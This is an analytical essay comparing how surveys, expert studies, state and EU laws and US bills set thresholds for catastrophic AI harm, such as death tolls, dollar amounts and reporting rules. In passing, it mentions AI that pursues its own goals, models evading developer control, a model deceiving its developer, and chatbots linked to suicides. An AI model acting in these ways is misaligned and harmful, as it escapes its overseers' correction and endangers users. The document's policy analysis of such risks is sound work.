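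For immediate harms the results were mixed, with little sign of distraction:

- **Capability** went up slightly in the first study (0.18 on the five-point scale). The third study found a smaller rise that didn't survive the correction.
- **Likelihood** showed no reliable change in either study that measured it.
- **Impact** fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale in the second study, just missing significance after the correction. In the third and larger study it showed no significant change.

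The fall in perceived impact is the one result that fits the critics' claim, and the failure to find it again counts against it.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read different headlines, so their experiments can show the effect of reading those headlines, but not the effect of years of such coverage. They also didn't measure how newspapers divide their space or governments their money, which is where critics expect the distraction to happen. Limited budgets can force a government to choose between risks more than worrying about one risk stops a reader from worrying about another. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender.

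In the third study, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact if they occurred. The impact ratings were probably similar because the scale was too short, not because participants thought the end of humanity would be no more significant than biased software. Someone who gives lost jobs 8 out of 10 has only two points left for extinction, however much worse they think it is. Ratings of this kind are a poor guide to how much harm people think counts as a catastrophe.

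In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. But the three ratings don't quite measure worry, since people can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely.

### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines convey little of the argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Soares summarise the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.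 The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That change was smaller than it sounds. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report the midpoint of each range, so a median respondent who went from 59% to 61% would have produced the same result. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people moved up at least one range and 6 moved down.

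The split between 29 and 6 is too lopsided to be chance, but without a comparison group it's hard to say what caused it. The arguments may have changed some people's minds. Others may have felt some pressure to agree after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the book, spoke at the event and co-wrote the study. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

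The audience was unusual even before the talk. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to nearly the same question, though the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

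The shift also depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers may be easier to persuade because the arguments are new to them or because they don't yet know the counterarguments, but ten experts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

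### Which messages make people want to act

People who believe that AI could end humanity may not act on that belief. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest.

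The method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important. But it doesn't measure how many people any message would move. Suppose a man would sign petitions about jobs, children and extinction, in that order of enthusiasm. His answers would rank extinction below the other two, even though he would sign all three. The test also recorded what people said would move them, not what they later did. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and the wording mattered. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

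The abstract overstates the result too. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary on the website of a co-publisher, Centre for Future Generations, repeats this claim. In the detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second-to-last for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and they wrote the paper to help campaigners do so. They think the case that AI poses a danger of extinction is sound, but that most people find the danger too frightening and too remote from their own lives to act on. They admit they haven't tested this explanation for AI. Their aim doesn't make the ranking wrong, since a campaign has good reason to want an accurate one, but it led them to look for which message works rather than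 which harm people consider worst.

They propose starting with harms such as suicides linked to chatbots and using the resulting pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes. They concede that such campaigns could stall after winning only age limits and parental controls. The state suits already combine the two kinds of demand. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas wants limits on advanced AI testing and on self-improving models until further safeguards are in place. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, a case built largely on harm to individual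 users would restrict the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

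## How many deaths or how much money do specialists' scales require?

Researchers set a minimum level of harm so that they can compare AI risks. For "catastrophic" harm, their minimums range from 1,000 deaths in an Australian survey to about 800 million in a forecasting survey. Most definitions also give a financial threshold as an alternative, so an event can qualify without killing anyone. The states that sued OpenAI could include both a teenager's suicide and the collapse of civilisation in one complaint because their claims required no minimum harm.

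### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues built the most detailed of these scales for their survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. To qualify, specialists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The survey was a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions anonymously several times and can change their answers after reading each other's answers and reasons. This is meant to clear up disagreements that come only from misread definitions, without anyone deferring to a famous colleague. The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three rounds.

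The 24 risks came from an MIT catalogue that condensed 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and scams to unemployment, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

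Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of reaching the top severity level, "catastrophic". The five risks with the highest average severity across all levels were AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design (21.5% chance of catastrophe), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), competition between developers or states (16.6%), the centralisation of power (18.0%) and false information (12.8%). AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, would rank above false information if the risks were ordered by the chance of catastrophe alone.

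Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The chance for competition fell to 7%, less than half its earlier figure. The team described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and concedes that the experts may have imagined different policies.

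All these figures are averages of opinion, and opinions differed most about the top level. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Some of the panelists volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The panelists were specialists in the subject but had no track record as forecasters. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the 18 figures can't be added together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

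### What the panel was rating

The scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. Three of them give a good idea of the whole:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
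| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

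The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

A loss of $50 billion has no level on Saeri and colleagues' scale, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, for both property damage and financial loss. The team explain that they first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found that too low, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold and left "severe" unchanged, because adding a sixth level would have made a long survey harder. One panel member asked which level to choose for a loss between the two.

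The physical column has no gap in its death tolls, but "severe" stretches from about a hundred deaths to a million. The column also switches between injuries, casualties and deaths, so a chemical leak that badly injured 500 people and killed nobody could count as "minor", which allows severe injuries without deaths, or "severe", which covers mass casualties. The top level has no upper limit, so it includes both a million deaths and human extinction, and readers can't tell from the published averages how much of the 21.5% was for extinction.

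If several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to the study's dashboard from MIT FutureTech. An outcome therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in at least one of ten areas. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a million deaths at 2%, of a $100 billion loss at 9% and of global democratic collapse at 3%. The expert should answer 14% if these outcomes never coincide, and 9% if they overlap as much as possible. In either case, readers can't tell from the answer that the expert put the chance of a million deaths at only 2%.

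The University of Queensland (2026) told the public that, unless something changes, there is at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is a fair report as long as readers understand that any one of these outcomes is enough.

Saeri and colleagues say that experts may have concentrated on money because it is easy to count, and that two experts rating the same risk may have pictured different routes to catastrophe. They also doubt that their ten descriptions of each level are equally bad. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They treat 10% as a convenient line for comparing 24 risks, and note that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

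### One disaster or five years of losses

The experts had to say how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", but the question also didn't specify whether the harm had to come from one event or could add up over the period. This ambiguity may have affected the results more than the gap did.

Some of the panel's published comments seem to assume that losses from separate incidents add up. Comments on false information, cyberattacks and fraud all refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which isn't in the scale. The figure most likely comes from dividing $100 billion by five years. The comment on false information supports this, since its writer doubts that anyone could keep the cost below $100 billion in five years. Anyone who counted this way and believed that AI scams already cost $20 billion a year would have to call a catastrophe close to certain. A colleague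 who believed the same about scams but pictured one enormous fraud might say 2%. The panel's average would then combine answers to two different questions.

Another member of the panel objected that the scale could rate a loss as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic. The scale doesn't count gains, so the lost wages count in full however much everyone else benefits.

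The scale's origins help to explain the difficulty. Saeri's team adapted the scale's levels from severity scales that Simon Mylius, later a co-author of the Delphi study, published in 2024, and from a framework for monitoring AI harms developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out the CSET framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* so that analysts could identify harms consistently and compare different sets of records. It lists the elements of an AI harm, such as an entity that experiences it and a direct link to AI, "without imposing a single interpretation", according to CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). That openness suits monitoring, but anyone who ranks harms has to impose an interpretation by deciding how large a financial loss is as severe as a given number of deaths.

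MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a related scale to rate incidents one at a time. Its makers say it therefore misses harms that build up across many events, such as job displacement. The Delphi panel had to apply much the same levels to inequality and unemployment, which are harms of that kind.

### A catastrophe for one country or for the world

Weeks before the first Delphi round, another group of specialists used a far lower line. In August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors published a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, security and law about five threats to Australia. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives the levels:

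| Level | Deaths | Economic cost (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1 to 8 | Under $20 million |
| Moderate | 9 to 40 | $20 million to $200 million |
| Significant | 41 to 200 | $200 million to $2 billion |
| Severe | 201 to 1,000 | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over $20 billion |

These levels leave no gaps, though they cover only deaths, injuries and money. The top level also includes more than 2,000 casualties. The period over which deaths are counted is less clear. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), defines "catastrophic" as over 1,000 deaths *per year*, but the key in the submission gives no period. A threat that killed 300 Australians a year for five years would be severe by the annual count and catastrophic by the total.

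The experts rated how bad each threat would be if it happened, and rated its likelihood separately. Fifty-four percent said that loss of control over an AI system would be catastrophic, 42% said the same of AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons, and 9% said so of agents that exceed their instructions. Loss of control was also the threat that the fewest experts (18%) thought likely to cause even moderate harm within five years. These figures are shares of experts, so they aren't comparable with the Delphi percentages, which are probabilities.

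Most of the gap between the Australian survey's threshold of 1,000 deaths and the Delphi study's threshold of one million reflects the difference in population. Australia has about 28 million people, roughly one in 300 of the world's population, so 1,000 Australian deaths are in proportion to about 300,000 worldwide. The Delphi threshold is still about three times as high. For money, the Australian threshold is higher relative to economic output. A$20 billion is around 0.7% of what Australia produces in a year, while US$100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian survey, is a co-author of the Delphi study, and Alexander Saeri contributed to both, so the same specialists can evidently work with either threshold, depending on whether they are advising one government or ranking risks for the whole world.

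Forecasters have accounted for population by setting the threshold as a percentage, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments used the same threshold, equal to 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues set theirs at one million. Saeri and colleagues give this difference as a reason why the tournaments produced much lower probabilities.

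The 10% line is very high. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people out of about 1.8 billion, or 3% to 6%, so it would fall short, as would both world wars. The five-year window also excludes slower catastrophes. If AI caused the deaths of 1% of humanity every year for twenty years, nearly a fifth of everyone would die, but never more than about 5% in any five years.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter for a textbook on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and the harm is geographically widespread. It gives the 1918 pandemic as an example, and includes mass unemployment and surveillance among the ways AI could cause such harm. Because people who lose their jobs count as affected, this threshold is far easier to meet than the forecasters' 10%, which counts only deaths. The chapter also uses "catastrophic"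 only for events from which humanity can recover and calls the rest existential, whereas the Delphi scale has one level for both.

### Dollars per death

Several of these definitions set a threshold of either a number of deaths or an amount of money. Dividing the money by the deaths shows how much the financial loss treated as equivalent to one death varies between definitions. The table adds three definitions from outside the surveys above: California's law, the 2008 book by Bostrom and Cirkovic, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Saeri and colleagues, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

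| Definition | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm event", Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| California's law | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| "Catastrophic", Good Ancestors | 1,000 | A$20 billion | A$20 million (about US$13 million) |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
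| "Catastrophic", Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest dollar-per-death figure is 20,000 times the lowest, but none of these scales was meant to put a price on a life. The thresholds are joined by "or", so either harm is enough by itself, and a drafter can choose each number for separate reasons. When Saeri's team raised its money threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, the ratio rose from $10,000 per death to $100,000, though nobody on the team had decided that lives were worth ten times more. The ratio also changes within a single scale. In the Australian scale, it rises from about A$2 million per death at the bottom of the "moderate" level to A$20 million at the bottom of "catastrophic", because the money increases tenfold with each level and the deaths only about fivefold.

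Still, the ratio determines whether a disaster crosses the money line or the death line first. A disaster that costs more per death than the definition's ratio crosses the money line first.

Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 and did about $125 billion of damage. An AI accident with those figures would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 230,000 people, more than a hundred times as many, but did about $10 billion of damage. An AI accident with those figures would probably be only severe. The scale's low ratio of dollars to deaths also makes it easier for a disaster to qualify as catastrophic if it strikes a rich country, where buildings and businesses cost more to replace.

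The forecasting question has the opposite imbalance. An AI-driven accident that killed 60 people would qualify even if it cost $50 million, a two-thousandth of the money threshold. The median expert's 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 therefore probably reflects mostly the risk of deaths, while the Delphi percentages may largely reflect the risk of financial losses. Both surveys use $100 billion as a threshold, but it is the lowest on the forecasters' scale and the highest on the Delphi scale. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, but not on the forecasters' scale, where a catastrophe requires 800 million deaths.

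The definitions also differ in which financial losses they count. California's law refers to property damage, so the lost wages of the million unemployed engineers would not count toward its dollar threshold.

### Harms without a unit

If AI helped a government keep power permanently, the Australian levels and the forecasters' questions would measure only the resulting deaths or costs. The Delphi scale does cover this kind of harm, which is the best reason to accept its other problems. But two careful readers could apply its wording differently, which is less of a problem with deaths and dollars because they can be counted.

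An authoritarian takeover of a country counts as "severe", the same level as a loss of between $100 million and $10 billion, and ranks below a loss of $100 billion. "Authoritarian lock-in" counts as "catastrophic". The difference seems to be permanence, though the scale doesn't define how long a regime has to last or whether lock-in within one small country is enough. Election interference is "minor" and ranks below a fraud that costs a company $2 million.

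The panel put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18.0%, but experts on it pictured that risk differently. One, explaining their choice of the three most worrying risks, imagined AI companies amassing personal data and selling it to a government for surveillance. Another, explaining a severity rating, imagined large firms squeezing out new AI laboratories, and chose "severe" because investors in the start-ups might lose between $100 million and $10 billion.

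The Delphi scale has no column for psychological harm, so a user whom a chatbot had driven into psychosis could be counted only under another area. The MIT tracker later added one. The Delphi scale also has no column for the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, although this was one of the 24 risks. The team told experts to use the human rights column instead and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many couldn't do so consistently, and the team left the results for this risk out of its main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant.

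Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on which harms belong at the same level. For authoritarian rule, such a panel could try counting person-years, so a dictatorship over 50 million people for twenty years would count as a billion. The panel would then have to decide how many person-years of dictatorship are as bad as one death. It also couldn't calculate a total for a regime that nobody can remove, because there would be no final year to count to.

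## Where do laws set the line?

American legislators have mostly left harms that can't be counted out of their laws on the largest AI models. These laws define catastrophe by casualties and property damage, so a company could help a government keep power forever without meeting the definition. The European Union's AI Act covers harm to rights and to society, but it sets no numerical threshold for either.

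### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" in several parts, and a risk must meet all of them. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The sentence opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". The legislature defined twelve terms in this chapter of the law, including "property" and "model weight", but not "foreseeable" or "material", so each developer has to interpret those two words.

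The next words require that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "materially contribute" to the harm. The model needn't be the main cause. Storage and internal use count, so the company needn't have released it.

To reach the numerical threshold, the model must help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so a chemical release that put 51 people in intensive care would meet the threshold even if nobody died. Property can be intangible, so wiped data or stolen designs could count.

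Either kind of harm must arise "from a single incident". This rule excludes a great deal, and the chapter doesn't define "incident". An explosion is clearly one incident, but a computer worm that spread through a thousand hospitals over six weeks might be one or a thousand. The choice would determine whether the deaths are counted together.

Finally, the model has to be doing one of three things:

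- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of "catastrophic" risk also has exclusions. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model, such as in a chemistry textbook. It also doesn't have to count harm from a model combined with other software if the model made no material contribution. The lawful activity of the federal government is exempt too, so if a federal agency lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 500 people, the risk of those deaths would not meet the definition.

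Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. Meeting the definition doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

The same Act also sets a much lower line for reporting. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, that is a "critical safety incident", and the company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is also reportable if it leads to an injury. If a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody is hurt. According to CalMatters (2025), these reports are exempt from public records requests and go instead to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions.

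The figures of 50 people and $1 billion may last a long time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to do so for "catastrophic risk".

### How the figures moved

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It concerned "critical harm", which included "mass casualties", a term the bill did not quantify, and damage of at least $500 million from certain kinds of conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, as quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" but called for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI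 was heading. In the passages the committee quotes, he did not object to the bill's threshold for harm.

SB 53 changed more than the line. Its predecessor would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The definition itself then changed between July and September 2025:

| | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
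|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage above $1 billion | To "rights in money or property" | To property, not counting a fall in the value of shares |
| What can be added together | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct or assist in one | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
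| Other crimes | Theft, extortion, any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion, theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but every other change in the table narrowed it. The committee's September analysis lists the narrowing among concessions "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold seems to have changed separately, because an undated analysis from the California Legislature already gives 50 but otherwise describes the bill as it stood in July.

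The change in the headline figure made the law stricter for a single chemical attack, but the law became weaker for a fraud that a model ran over several months, because it no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also had a stricter test of causation, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December with amendments that replaced this wording.

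The New York and California laws still differ in what they require. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Because the laws share a definition, a company that sells in both states can assess a model against it once, which gives the next state a practical reason to copy it too.

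### Europe's two definitions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes. The first is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", so a single death qualifies. The others are a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

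Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Companies that make these models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents.

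Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document they can follow to show that they comply with the Act, must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. California's list includes risks similar to the first three but nothing like harmful manipulation. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, including two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a number of deaths at which a risk counts as systemic.

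*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. That is right, but comparing Europe's one death with California's 51 casualties exaggerates the difference. Europe's one death triggers a report about something that has already happened, and California's closest equivalent is the critical safety incident, for which a single injury can be enough. The rules differ mainly in which injuries count. In California, one death is reportable only if it follows from a loss of control or from theft of or tampering with the model's weights, whereas in Europe it could follow from ordinary use.

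Vague terms also weaken both systems. California doesn't define "material", and a European company has to decide what makes an effect on society "significant". But a California developer knows that a risk of ten deaths is too small to count, whereas the European text sets no comparable minimum.

### The bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law yet sets a threshold for catastrophic harm from AI. The main bills differ more over what the government could do than over what counts as catastrophic.

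The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, copies most of California's definition, including the threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it adds "cyber" weapons to the list of conduct, and it covers any weapons help that isn't publicly available, while California requires "expert-level" help. A model that gave hackers a new way into a power grid could therefore fall under the bill even if people directed the attack at every step.

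The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The orders could cover models that a company uses only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Much would depend on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Because a catastrophic risk is a risk and not an event, one could argue that it is present as soon as it is foreseeable and material, in which case "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might instead decide that the disaster itself has to be close, which would make the power much harder to use.

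The bill would also have outside organisations, licensed by the government, assess whether the largest developers had reduced a model's catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it, given the probability and size of both, so a model could pass while still posing a catastrophic risk.

For reporting, loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights would be critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. California had removed this provision, and the sponsors restored it. *Congress moves at tech pace* says, "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

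Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three in December. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. That reverses the usual burden, since officials using an emergency power have to show that a model is dangerous enough to stop. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

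Hashim and his colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, though the Secretary's emergency power to block models would apply almost at once. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described that power in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Her phrase gives no number, so an official would have to decide whether a danger to 20 people was serious enough, a kind of question that California's definition settles.

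A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might unintentionally exclude the attack that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident", which must occur outside structured testing and involve a system that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

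### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Its thresholds match California's, but it covers fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. It omits chemical weapons and theft.

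Anthropic's draft bill would not let the government block a model that might kill only a few people, but it would still require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the government "would not be able to regulate" such a model. The limit is still serious. Baker Botts, a law firm, observes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so officials who wanted to block a model would have to argue from what it might do next.

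Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would also have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

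The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill share a threshold of 50 people but give very different protection. The Commerce Secretary could issue an order under the FRONTIER Act but could only ask for one under Anthropic's draft.

Anthropic has partly backed away from the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording on state laws. In his statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation, including independent testing and government authority to block models judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

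### Four events

The four events below show where the definitions differ. Suppose that each involves a model large enough to be covered by both California's law and the EU's rules on systemic risk, and that its developer could have foreseen the danger.

| Event | California: catastrophic risk? | EU: serious incident? | EU: systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack kills 60 people | Depends on the weapon | Yes | Yes for a chemical weapon, arguable for a bomb |
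| Forty users of one chatbot die by suicide over two years | No | Yes, for each death the chatbot led to | Arguable |
| A cyberattack costs $3 billion, mostly in lost business | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| AI manipulates an election on a large scale | No | Only if it breaches rules that protect rights | Yes |

**The attack.** The 60 deaths came from a single incident, so they pass California's threshold of more than 50. The attack meets the state's definition if the model gave the killers expert-level help in making nerve gas and they couldn't have found much the same information elsewhere. It doesn't if the model helped them plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, because an ordinary bomb isn't on the list of weapons and the model was neither acting without human oversight nor evading control. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers both cases if the AI system directly or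 indirectly led to the deaths.

California's definition excludes the 40 suicides because there are fewer than 51 deaths, the deaths are separate incidents, and encouraging suicide isn't among the listed crimes. Either of the last two reasons would exclude even 4,000 suicides. In Europe, each death could be a serious incident on its own, but someone would have to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is just as hard as in the American lawsuits over such deaths. Together, the deaths would also be a systemic risk if they amounted to a significant effect on public health.

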